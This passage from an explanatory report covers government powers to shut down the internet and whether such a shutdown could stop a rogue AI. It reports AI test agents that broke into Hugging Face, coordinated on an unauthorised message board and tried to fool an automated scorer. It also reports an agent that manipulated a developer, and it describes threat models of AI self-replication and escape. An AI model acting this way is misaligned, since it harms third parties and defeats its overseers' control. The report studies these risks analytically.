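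A hurricane could thus justify closing mobile masts but not cutting a fibre line, while a threatened attack by another country could justify both. The section doesn't define a "threat of war" or require a judge's approval. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) stresses that the president doesn't need the consent of Congress either. Owners can claim compensation when the government uses their equipment. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine and up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if they meant to harm the country.

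No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet, so no court has ruled on whether the section allows a shutdown or how it fits with the constitutional right to free speech. The power would also be hard to use quickly because so many American networks have their own links abroad.

### The 2010 bill and its revision

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunications networks, to take protective measures. Those measures would have had to be the least disruptive feasible. A declaration would have lasted 30 days. Under a version amended in committee, the president could have extended it to a total of 120 days before needing congressional approval.

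The sponsors argued that a cyberattack on a power grid or a bank could do enormous damage within minutes, and that nobody had clear authority to coordinate a response among private companies. They also argued that section 706 already gave the president a much cruder power, with no duty to notify Congress, and that their bill would make him less likely to use it. This was a reasonable criticism of section 706, but the 2010 bill would have left that section in force.

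Lieberman damaged his own case in a CNN interview that month by saying that China's government could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that "we need to have that here too". Reporters were soon calling his legislation the "kill switch bill".

About two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to the bill's sponsors asking for changes. Much of the infrastructure the bill covered carries ordinary people's speech, so the groups worried that an emergency order to protect a network could also limit what people said over it. They wanted the bill to require that any measure affecting speech be narrowly tailored to the emergency.

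The argument became much more heated in January 2011, when Egypt's government disconnected the country from the internet. The sponsors said President Mubarak's shutdown was wrong and that their bill was about external attacks, not silencing critics. A committee aide told Wired that if hackers were about to reach the Hoover Dam's floodgate controls, the government could order that system off the internet. The agency that runs the dam replied that the system wasn't connected to the internet. A simpler safeguard may be for operators to keep their most dangerous equipment offline all the time.

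In February 2011 the sponsors introduced a revised version, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. It stated that neither the president nor any other federal official had the authority to shut down the internet, regardless of section 706. It also let companies go to court to challenge the government's decision to classify their systems as critical. The ACLU still objected, because the president could order parts of the network disconnected without shutting down the whole internet. Michelle Richardson, its legislative counsel, argued that the government should have to get a court order first.

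Neither version reached a vote of the full Senate. Lieberman and Collins left the emergency powers out of their next bill, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which failed anyway. The opponents had prevented a new power, but also the explicit limit that the revised bill would have put on section 706. That section was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026, under the title *War powers of President*.

### Cutting mobile service: SOP 303 and the San Francisco stations

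American authorities have cut mobile service on a small scale without using section 706. After bombers attacked London's transport system on 7 July 2005, officials in New York shut off mobile service in four road tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to detonate a bomb. They didn't warn the carriers or the public.

The confusion led the federal government to adopt Standing Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) in 2006. A state's homeland security adviser or a federal official can ask for a shutdown of mobile service in one place, such as a tunnel, or across a metropolitan area. A coordination centre in the Department of Homeland Security then asks questions to check that the request is genuine and necessary before passing it to the carriers. The centre also handles the request to restore service. The government describes the process as voluntary, so SOP 303 doesn't settle whether a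 carrier would have to obey.

San Francisco's regional transit system, BART, could cut mobile service in its underground stations on its own because it controlled the equipment there. On 11 August 2011 it switched off service at several stations for about three hours to disrupt a planned protest over a police shooting. BART said that an earlier protest had disrupted trains and that crowded platforms were dangerous. The protest never took place, so BART arguably got what it wanted, but it also cut off passengers who had nothing to do with the protest and might have needed to call for help. Commentators compared BART to Mubarak, and hackers broke into one of its websites.

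That December, BART adopted a policy limiting future cuts to extraordinary circumstances, such as strong evidence that someone planned to set off a bomb by phone. California went further in 2013 with a law requiring government bodies to get a judge's approval before interrupting communications to protect public safety. The judge must find that the service is being used for something unlawful, that waiting would cause serious danger, and that the order is narrow enough to protect lawful speech. In an extreme emergency, officials may act first but must apply to a judge within six hours.

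The BART episode also prompted a lawsuit about SOP 303. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the Department of Homeland Security for the text in 2012. The department first said it couldn't find the document, then found it and withheld nearly all of it. EPIC sued and won in the district court in 2013. But in 2015 an appeals court accepted that publication could endanger lives, and in January 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. EPIC received only a heavily redacted version.

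The department had two main arguments for secrecy. If bombers knew the procedure, they might find a way to keep a network running long enough to detonate a device. And if anyone could read the questions used to verify a request, an impostor might answer them and shut down a network. The second argument is a good reason to hide the questions, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know the grounds on which officials may cut off their phones.

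### The United Kingdom's existing powers

British ministers could probably order a shutdown under existing law. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister tell Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or service. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. The minister does not need a judge's approval first, but the culture ministry said in 2011 that companies could appeal to a tribunal and that any decision would have to comply with the Human Rights Act.

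Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can also make temporary emergency regulations on almost any subject. It can do so only if an emergency threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security, and existing laws are too slow or too weak to deal with it. The regulations must be proportionate. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within a week of receiving them.

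Since 2016, a minister has also been able to give a telecoms company a secret national security notice requiring it to take specified steps. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice, so British law already requires prior judicial approval for one kind of order to network operators.

The United Kingdom has used a narrower power, which reserves mobile networks for the emergency services. On 7 July 2005, the officials coordinating the response to the London bombings decided not to use it. The City of London Police nevertheless asked the operator O2 to restrict its network around Aldgate station, and the restriction lasted more than four hours. O2 estimated that hundreds of thousands of calls, and perhaps more than a million, may have failed, according to the London Assembly's 2006 review of the attacks.

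The table compares the main laws and bills described so far.

| Law or bill | What can trigger it | Who decides | Time limit | Judge first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 rules | Public emergency or public safety | Senior home ministry official | 15 days per order | No |
| US section 706, radio | War, disaster or other national emergency | President | None stated | No |
| US section 706, wire | State or threat of war | President | Six months after the threat ends | No |
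| US bill of 2010, as amended | National cyber emergency | President | 30 days, or 120 with extensions, unless Congress agrees to more | No |
| UK Communications Act 2003 | National security, public safety or health | Minister, through Ofcom | None fixed | No |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Serious emergency that other laws can't handle | Ministers, then Parliament | 30 days | No |
| California, 2013 | Unlawful use of the service and serious danger | Judge | Set by the court order | Yes, or within six hours in an extreme emergency |

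### Later governments may misuse the power

Many critics think better drafting wouldn't be enough and would rather the government had no off-switch at all, because the officials who write a shutdown law can't choose who will use it later. Officials also tend to stretch words like "emergency" and "public safety". West Bengal's government, for example, used a power meant for public emergencies to stop students cheating. The magazine Reason gives an American example of the danger, recounting that Franklin Roosevelt told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to acquire a national broadcast network for the government. The chairman also ran a wartime communications board whose powers came from section 706.

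Supporters reply that a well-written law can restrain a government that would otherwise improvise. Togo's government cut the internet without any law authorizing it, so withholding the legal power doesn't guarantee that a government won't order a shutdown. But Togo lost in court because it had no such law. A vague statute would have made the shutdown easier to defend, so a new law protects people only if its limits are tight enough to make up for the loss of that legal challenge.

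A law that allows a shutdown only for particular events, such as an attack in progress on the power grid, is harder to use against a protest than one that refers to public order. But an official still has to decide whether the event has happened, and under section 706 that official is the president, who also benefits from the decision.

Time limits help if they apply to the whole shutdown. India's 15-day cap applies to each order, so officials may be able to issue one after another. The amended 2010 bill was better in this respect, because after 120 days the president would have needed Congress's approval to continue, and some members would presumably have faced pressure from constituents to restore access.

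Prior judicial approval most directly prevents officials from judging their own case. Courts would have time to rule on most shutdowns, because officials know the dates of exams, elections and marches in advance, so the usual objection that courts are too slow for an emergency isn't convincing in those cases. California's six-hour rule covers most of the rest. The more serious weakness is that judges often defer to the government on national security, as India's did over Kashmir, and in many countries the courts aren't independent enough to refuse.

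### Attackers may seize it

Anyone who can impersonate the government could also use its off-switch. In 2013, hackers broke into a Montana television station's emergency alert equipment and broadcast a warning about zombies. A false order to disconnect a country would be far more harmful, and a hostile state could use it to cut off hospitals and banks without attacking them one by one.

Narrow triggers and time limits do little to stop an attacker from hijacking a shutdown system, because the attacker will ignore them. Judicial approval could help a bit if carriers had to confirm every order with a court before acting. A better defence is to have no central control system to capture. If people at each of several dozen companies must check an order and carry it out themselves, an attacker has to fool all of them. Russia's remotely controlled filtering equipment is more exposed, since a single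 command can reach hundreds of networks.

Every extra check makes an unwarranted shutdown less likely but also delays a warranted one. The delay hardly matters when the shutdown is a response to a planned protest, but it could make a shutdown useless against a cyberattack that spreads in minutes.

Publication can also conflict with security, as the SOP 303 case showed. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to publish who can order a shutdown, on what grounds and for how long, and to publish each order when it takes effect, while keeping passwords and verification questions secret. India's rules already require most of these disclosures, and nobody seems to have argued that they made the country's networks easier to attack.

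### It may give authoritarian states cover

Democracies that keep an off-switch make it harder to criticise governments that use one. Lieberman's reference to China gave his opponents a comparison to use against him. During riots in England in August 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that the government was considering whether to stop people using social media to plot violence. China's state-run Global Times welcomed the proposal and remarked that Western media used to criticise developing countries for restricting speech. The British government soon dropped the idea.

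It's much less clear that such talk causes any shutdowns. Governments that want to silence protesters have their own reasons, and they can already cite the telecommunications treaty. Togo's government defended its 2017 shutdown by pointing to the risk of civil war, and didn't need an American or British example. Such talk probably has only a small effect, and it affects diplomacy more than the decision to cut the internet.

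Supporters of a regulated power add that democracies could set a useful example by requiring a published order, an independent judge's approval and an early end date. They argue that authoritarian governments would then have to explain why their own shutdowns lacked these safeguards. But those governments might copy the power without the safeguards. Section 706 and the British act of 2003 would be poor models because neither requires a judge's approval before the president or ministers can act.

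## Why would anyone cut connections to stop a rogue AI?

Several of the powers described so far are broad enough to use against a rogue AI, though no legislature wrote any of them with that in mind. A government would have reason to use them this way only if the AI's developer could no longer switch it off. The argument for cutting connections therefore starts with an AI that has left its developer's computers and what it would need to keep running.

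### What a rogue AI would need the network for

An AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights. To copy itself, a rogue AI would have to send this file to another computer. It would need somewhere to run, so it would have to rent machines from a cloud company or break into someone else's. To pay rent, it would have to earn or steal money. Its copies would have to exchange messages to work together, and it might need to persuade people to do things it couldn't do itself.

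A rogue AI would normally use the internet to copy itself, find machines, raise money, coordinate and influence people, so cutting the links would make all of these harder at once. It would also affect copies that nobody has found yet, because a shutdown affects everyone behind the gateway. By contrast, a bank can freeze an account only once it knows which one to freeze, and a cloud company can turn off a customer's machines only once it suspects that customer.

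Cutting connections could give defenders more time. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue AI are running. Each day, the copies add new ones equal to some percentage of the total, and defenders find and remove another percentage.

| Situation | Added per day | Removed per day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 10% | 4% | About 5,700 |
| Shutdown, defenders slowed | 1% | 2% | About 740 |
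| Shutdown, defenders slowed badly | 1% | 0.5% | About 1,160 |

The shutdown in the second row lets some traffic through, and it halves the speed of the clean-up because defenders use the internet too. It still turns rapid growth into slow decline, so a cut doesn't have to be perfect to help. But the number of copies would take more than two months to halve, and in the third row it never falls. A shutdown helps only if it hinders the AI more than the people hunting for it.

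A leaky shutdown would also hinder some activities much more than others. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. If a shutdown left only 1% of that capacity, the transfer would take about nine days, but a short message would still arrive almost at once. Copying is therefore probably the easiest of the five activities to obstruct, and coordination the hardest.

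Supporters can also argue that service returns after a shutdown, but control over a powerful AI might not. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, accept this asymmetry and say that weak evidence doesn't justify inaction. But they recommend sustained investment in testing, and they warn against both short-term alarm and dismissal. A shutdown can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient whose ambulance never came, so the asymmetry doesn't justify a shutdown on every suspicion.

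### METR's rogue replication model

METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, did much to shape the current version of the scenario. In early 2023, when it was still part of another organisation, the group tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before release and found it ineffective at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which describes how a more capable system might do these things.

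The sequence starts when a model gets out of its developer's control. The developer may have published the weights, a thief may have taken them, or the model may have copied them out itself. The model then raises money, for instance through online fraud, and spends it on computers to run more copies, which raise more money and buy more computers. The copies spread over many hidden sites so that the authorities can't close them all at once. Finally, when there are enough copies to do the work of thousands or even millions of people, they use their numbers to cause serious harm. METR tentatively concluded that nothing decisively ruled out growth on this scale.

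The growth step works only if each copy earns more than it costs to run. That isn't guaranteed, because a rogue AI would be competing with human fraudsters who can use similar models and can also do things in person, such as visit a bank.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes the escape similarly in Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), an Associated Press story. An AI system that found a way to run on a cloud company's hardware would no longer be tied to its developer, he says: "They can't unplug you." Either it would be paying for the service itself or the people paying wouldn't know it was there.

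Another difficulty, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that nobody has the authority to shut down such a population everywhere. Companies can retire their own agents, but copies they believe they have retired might keep running elsewhere without oversight. This makes an internet off-switch look attractive, since governments do have authority over the networks in their own countries.

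### What the replication tests have found

*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computers, installing a working copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running out of human reach. According to its abstract, it has 86 tasks in 20 families. The institute ran them in a closed environment and simulated outside services where it could.

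In the first published results, from spring 2025, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. The scoring was generous, because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task at least once in ten independent attempts has only about a 7% chance on each attempt. The single-attempt rate is the more realistic measure if the first failure would alert a security team, while the ten-attempt rate is fairer if the model can fail without consequence.

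The models were good at handling cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency payments. They failed the identity checks that banks use, and struggled to get past realistic protection of the weights and to set up copies that would last.

Later results show rapid improvement. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the RepliBench evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at the early stages than at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system must complete every stage without being noticed. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

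A model that can't do the component tasks in these tests probably can't replicate, but one that can do each task in a simplified setting may still fail to combine them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems outside human control, describes a second benchmark, SOCK, on which models showed a similar pattern of success on lower-level tasks.

Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade. They assessed two studies and found them in conflict. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that models could replicate, while RepliBench found that they fell short. The studies disagree less than this suggests, because neither showed a system replicating for long without human help against realistic obstacles. The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that replication will happen. Uuk and colleagues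 also count RepliBench as evidence against replication. *Signals in the Noise* notes, however, that the benchmark's creators thought the full capability could emerge within a few model generations. Both readings are fair, because the early scores were too low for replication but were rising quickly.

These results cover models up to 2025, so they can't settle what the stronger models of late 2026 could do.

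Whether a model would try to escape is a separate question from whether it could. When the institute published its trends report, it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. But in the RepliBench announcement it suggested that the main barrier might be a lack of capability rather than motivation, because models in some other researchers' experiments had tried to copy out their own weights. Uuk and colleagues are more doubtful about such experiments because the scenarios were artificial and often pushed the model strongly, so it may have been playing a role or following instructions.

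### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated, and Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports its counts. About 700 agents directly attacked the company over six days, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, or nearly 60 each. (The four days in Representative Lieu's account may refer to a different part of the episode.)

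The agents seem to have been concerned mainly with the test itself. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* explains that they were trying to understand how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI separately disclosed that some of its agents had used a public wiki as a message board.

Other organisations then reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, and Meta reported something similar. The AI Security Institute documented an agent that invented false identities and tried to manipulate a software developer into approving malicious code.

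Together, these incidents meet some of the conditions in METR's model. The agents got into other people's machines, coordinated in large numbers and, in the British case, tried to influence a person. The published accounts don't describe an AI copying its weights to outside computers or covering its own costs, the steps that would put it beyond its developer's reach.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw the Hugging Face attack as a sign of a much larger threat. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* reports that he worried a swarm of agents could, in six to 12 months, be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to increase if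 AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

Some security professionals find at least part of this credible. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars of damage. The swarms would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals around the world, which lends this some support. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti adds that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could do real harm without being very clever.

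*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, not for an internet off-switch. The damage it describes would justify only a short worldwide shutdown. If 5% of a world economy of about $110 trillion depends on the internet, a global shutdown would cost about $15 billion a day by the Brookings method, or $300 billion in three weeks. The real cost would probably be much higher, for the reasons given earlier. Only a threat worse than a very expensive botnet would justify a longer shutdown.

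### The sceptics' reply

Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, doesn't think the agents went rogue. He told the Associated Press that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because their training rewarded them for it. He blames the "extremely lax" security of the test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, describes the Hugging Face hack as negligence. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, but his description reflects poorly on the company.

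The conditions of the test support Misra and Guerrero-Saade. Sabin points out that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, the filters that would normally stop them from hacking, because it was testing how well they could hack. Their behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how often a released model would hack. If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, the obvious remedy is building better test environments, which would cost very little compared with disconnecting a country.

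Others doubt that a takeover of the internet is feasible, whatever the agents' motives. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls it nearly impossible and very expensive, since the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security company Expel complains that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they could happen. Amodei's forecast is open to that criticism because he gave few specifics.

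Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says a traditional botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the computing power to run it. He calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can watch the agents and cut them off, and even if they use an openly available model, someone has to pay for the computers.

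John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a rogue AI would have very little room to escape human control, because the most capable models need massive data centres to run and few places in the world could host them. He would take the fears more seriously if there were evidence that a model could replicate on other systems. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) claims to provide roughly that kind of evidence, but adds that an AI acting on its own initiative faces more barriers than an AI worm that people launch deliberately.

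Thickstun's objection is strong for now but may weaken. The AI Security Institute estimated in its trends report that openly available models trailed the best proprietary ones by only four to eight months. If models of a given ability also keep getting cheaper to run, more places will be able to host them.

Much of the disagreement about the agents' motives makes little difference to a victim. Hugging Face had intruders in its systems whether the agents were pursuing a goal of their own or trying to pass a badly designed test. Motives matter more for predicting what happens next. An agent trying to pass a test has no obvious reason to keep going once the test is over, while one trying to preserve itself would have a reason to resist being stopped. The incidents are good evidence that developers can fail to confine their agents, but weak evidence that the agents would try to escape permanently.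 Carelessness is still dangerous, because a company that left one test environment insecure could leave another insecure when the model inside is more capable.

### When disconnection would matter

Disconnection is relevant only if the rogue AI is running on machines that its developer doesn't control and it still depends on the network.

If a rogue AI is running on its developer's own machines, shutting down the model is enough to stop it. This summer's incidents appear to have been of this kind, since the agents reached outside systems but the models running them stayed on the developers' machines. If the AI has moved to rented machines, the cloud company can still switch it off. A government would have reason to consider cutting network connections only if those able to stop the AI directly could not find it or refused to act.

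Dependence on the network is more complicated, because it varies with where the AI's model runs. Some agents consist of a small program that sends every decision to a model running elsewhere, and the program can do very little without a connection. But the model's host can also stop such an agent, so a shutdown would be least necessary against the agents it disables most effectively. Other agents would carry their own weights and run on the machine they had reached. Disconnection could contain these agents, but they could keep running on that machine.

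The test results suggest that an early escape would probably leave an AI quite dependent on the network. The models of 2025 did best at renting computers and moving money, which both need a connection, and worst at keeping copies running. Disconnection could seriously hamper such a system if people recognised the danger soon enough. A much more capable system might have prepared for disconnection before anyone considered ordering it.

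## Could the whole internet be shut down to stop a rogue AI?

If a rogue AI had copies in dozens of countries, disconnecting one country would leave the copies in the others able to work together. Separating all of them would take a global shutdown. In his RAND paper, Vermeer examines whether the United States could carry one out. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he studied this because people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

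He assumes that the authorities have already identified a catastrophic threat to humanity and to the survival of the US government, and that the United States acts alone, at short notice, with a measure that reaches the whole world. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He also excludes military strikes on power or computing sites, because he doubts they could work globally.

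He thinks some of the excluded measures are probably essential to an overall strategy. So the paper tests the options that need the least cooperation from other countries, and these aren't necessarily the most promising.

### Stopping the backbone

A few very large carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, form what people usually call the internet's backbone. They exchange traffic with one another for free, and smaller networks pay for access to the rest of the internet. Vermeer thinks nearly the entire internet would become unreachable if all the Tier 1 networks withdrew their BGP routes at once, much as Egypt's four main providers did in 2011.

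*Shaping the Internet* (2018), a study of internet exchange points, provides the best support for this. It found that Tier 1 networks advertise only about 10% of the internet's addresses themselves, but can reach about 99% through their own networks and their customers'.

However, a carrier that can reach an address may not be the only route to it. Arnold, He and colleagues measured how much of the internet four cloud companies could reach without the backbone (*Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet*, 2020). They mapped the connections between networks from public routing data, then added links found by sending test traffic from rented machines inside Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The public data showed 818 networks directly connected to Google, and the test traffic raised that count to 7,757. Without the Tier 1 networks and the next tier of large carriers, each cloud company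 could still reach at least 76% of the internet's networks.

Many smaller networks could also stay partly connected without the backbone. APNIC's *Unpacking a flattened Internet* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that 8,374 networks could each reach at least 1,000 others without the large carriers.

These figures are six years old and count networks rather than people or traffic, and the map can't show whether the remaining links could carry the extra traffic. Even so, they seriously weaken the assumption that stopping the Tier 1 networks would be enough. Vermeer also doubts it, because a very capable AI might set up new routes through machines it controlled. The cloud study suggests that an AI on a rented cloud machine might not need new routes, since many of the ordinary ones would still work.

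The US government could also try to order the four cloud companies to disconnect, since all four are American. It would have much less power over the backbone, because it would need to control nearly all the Tier 1 networks at once. No official list of these networks exists, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based abroad. Unlike the companies in Egypt, which all faced the same police, these carriers answer to different governments, some of which might forbid them to comply. Vermeer also expects monitoring systems to detect such a large disruption and probably trigger automatic measures to reverse it.

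He also looks at the systems that networks use to check signed routing records, since these depend on a few central authorities. North Korea's mistake in 2025 showed that bad records can take a small country mostly offline. But too few networks have adopted the strictest version of these checks for bad records to shut down the internet worldwide.

A complete shutdown would require every network to withdraw its routes. Vermeer puts the number at about 200,000, which seems too high. *BGP in 2025* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, counted 77,900 networks in the main routing table at the start of 2026, of which 11,400 carried traffic for others. The larger figure may include networks that have registered but don't advertise routes. The lower count doesn't make a complete shutdown much more plausible, because if 99% of the 11,400 obeyed an order, 114 would still be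 carrying other networks' traffic.

### Switching off the root name servers

Vermeer thinks DNS might be the easier target. Only 12 organisations operate the root name servers at the top of its hierarchy. Nine are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are all friendly to the United States.

The operators run 13 named root servers, each of which is a group of machines in many places that share an address. Make Tech Easier, citing the operators' website, reports that there were 2,003 of these machines or clusters on 11 August 2026. An operator would have to shut down all of its sites. If only the nine American operators did this, the shutdown would be much less than three-quarters complete. The operators' *FAQ* explains that each of them serves the whole internet from at least one site, so the three foreign operators could keep answering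 everyone's queries if they could handle the load.

The operators would probably resist. In their *FAQ*, they commit to serving all users and networks equally, and say they may politely decline or ignore requests to block particular countries. A legal order would be harder to ignore, but it isn't clear that the president could issue one. For wire communication, section 706 requires a war or threat of war, and no court has decided whether a rogue AI could count as either.

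If all 12 organisations did stop their root servers, most people wouldn't notice at first. Other DNS servers store the root's answers and reuse them, so typically fewer than 1% of lookups need a new answer from the root. The operators say stored answers last up to two days, while Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after one. These estimates are roughly compatible, because if the stored answers were evenly spread in age when the root servers stopped, about half would expire on the first day and the rest on the second.

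Some networks could keep working for longer. Administrators can keep a complete copy of the root's records, and seven of the 13 root servers offer one for download. Russia's 2019 law requires a national DNS for this kind of failure, so switching off the root servers might do less damage in Russia than in the United States. Other countries could set up replacement servers, but moving everyone to them would take work because, as IANA's *Root Servers*, a page by the body that keeps the internet's central registers, notes, much DNS software comes with the existing root servers' addresses built in.

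The approach also assumes that the AI can't use stored numerical addresses. Vermeer doubts that and calls DNS "a solution to a human problem". This may slightly understate the effect of losing DNS, because a rogue AI that wanted to rent computers or move money would depend on cloud companies and banks, and many of their systems would stop working. But copies that already knew one another's addresses could keep exchanging messages, while hospitals and security teams lost most of the online services they use. A government would need to control fewer organisations to shut down DNS than to carry out any other kind of global shutdown, but doing so would probably do more harm to people than to the AI.

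### Disconnecting cables and exchange points

Both approaches leave the cables intact, so an AI could still use the cables if it found a way around the missing routes or names. Physical disconnection would be more robust, but Vermeer considers it impossible to complete in any useful amount of time. It would take near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people unplugging equipment at hundreds of sites.

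The task has grown since he wrote. In early 2025, he cited more than 600 submarine cables, active or planned. Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, counts 607 in service and another 102 planned. Burdette's employer, the research company TeleGeography, had counted 570 in service a year earlier. Its 2026 map shows 1,893 landing stations, where the cables come ashore.

A US order would directly affect only a small share of these cables. TeleGeography counted 96 active cables landing in the United States, about 16% of the 596 then in service worldwide. Burdette lists only 14 cable systems across the Atlantic, so it is much easier to imagine severing most of the capacity between two continents than severing it everywhere.

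Exchange points are harder to count. Vermeer cites a total above 1,500 from the Internet Society and one above 1,000 from an industry database. The Internet Society (2025) has since changed its method and lowered its total. Finch (2025), in *Internet Society Pulse*, reports that three directories listed 1,102, 1,205 and 1,256 exchange points in September 2025, so "more than 1,000" is the safer figure.

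A government might not need to close them all. Vermeer suggests that disabling the largest 10 to 20, along with important groups of cables, could disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. This is the most practical version of the idea, but some of the evidence for it is poor. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50–70% of all internet traffic passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016. Stronge (2019), in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?*, shows why this is very unlikely. Only 23% of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States, and the Washington area, which includes northern Virginia, had about 9% of that share, or roughly 2% of the world total.

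The 2% figure is for international capacity, which leaves out traffic that stays within a country. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for Virginia's share of all traffic. Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, asked several people who knew the industry about the 70% claim, and none believed it. It also cites a state report that put northern Virginia's share of the world's data-centre capacity at 13%. Stronge told the site that his case had become stronger, because the US share of international bandwidth in use fell from 30% in 2019 to 25% by 2024. Closing Loudoun County's data centres would do enormous damage, but it almost certainly wouldn't stop most of the world's traffic.

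An exchange point can also be very large without being very international. The exchange in São Paulo has more than 1,700 members and handles peaks above 40 terabits a second. Vermeer lists it among those that carry an unusually large share of international traffic, but *Peering market at a glance* (Luciani and Souter, 2026) explains that much of Brazil's traffic stays in the country, partly because its neighbours don't speak Portuguese. Closing the exchange would mostly disrupt connections within Brazil.

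Large companies increasingly bypass the public exchanges by connecting their networks privately. Luciani and Souter report that members of two European exchanges, LINX and Namex, send far more traffic over private links than over the public equipment. Both work for Namex, and outsiders can't check the comparison because it relies on private information from members. But it fits Vermeer's observation that content companies have built private fibre networks and even submarine cables. Satellites and domestic lines would also keep working if the exchanges were disrupted. Vermeer concludes that disrupting every exchange point in the world would probably slow global traffic rather than halt it.

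### What a partial shutdown would slow down

Any realistic shutdown would let some traffic through, so it would hinder the copying of AI models much more than coordination between agents. OpenAI's agents exchanged at least 70,000 messages and files during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If these averaged 10 kilobytes each, which is only a guess, they came to about 700 megabytes. The table roughly compares the time needed to send that much data with the time needed to copy models of one terabyte and 100 gigabytes.

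| Speed of the connection | Copy a 1-terabyte model | Copy a 100-gigabyte model | Send 700 megabytes of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 9 minutes |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 93 days | 16 hours |

If a shutdown slowed the AI's connections from one gigabit a second to 10 megabits a second, sending all the messages would still take only nine minutes of a six-day attack. Even the slowest connection in the table could carry them in less than a day.

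Slower connections would greatly slow the AI's spread. If each copy of the larger model constantly sent out new copies, one at a time, and always found a free machine, the number of copies would double every 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second. One copy would become about 1,000 in 22 hours. At 10 megabits a second, the same growth would take three months. In practice, the supply of suitable machines would probably limit an AI this large long before time did, because it needs expensive hardware.

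The shutdown would be less effective against smaller models, which copy faster, as the table shows, or against an AI that used several connections at once. More importantly, shutting down international links doesn't slow the network inside a building, so an AI that had got one copy into a large data centre could spread to the other machines there at full speed. However, some kinds of joint work need far more data than messages do, so copies would struggle to train a new model together over slow links.

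A partial shutdown would therefore help most while the AI had only a few copies. In Vermeer's scenario, the AI may already have spread around the world, in which case much of the copying that a shutdown could obstruct would be over. He expects the physical approach to seriously impede both spreading and coordination, but these figures support his claim about spreading much more strongly than his claim about coordination.

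### Removing the AI without the internet

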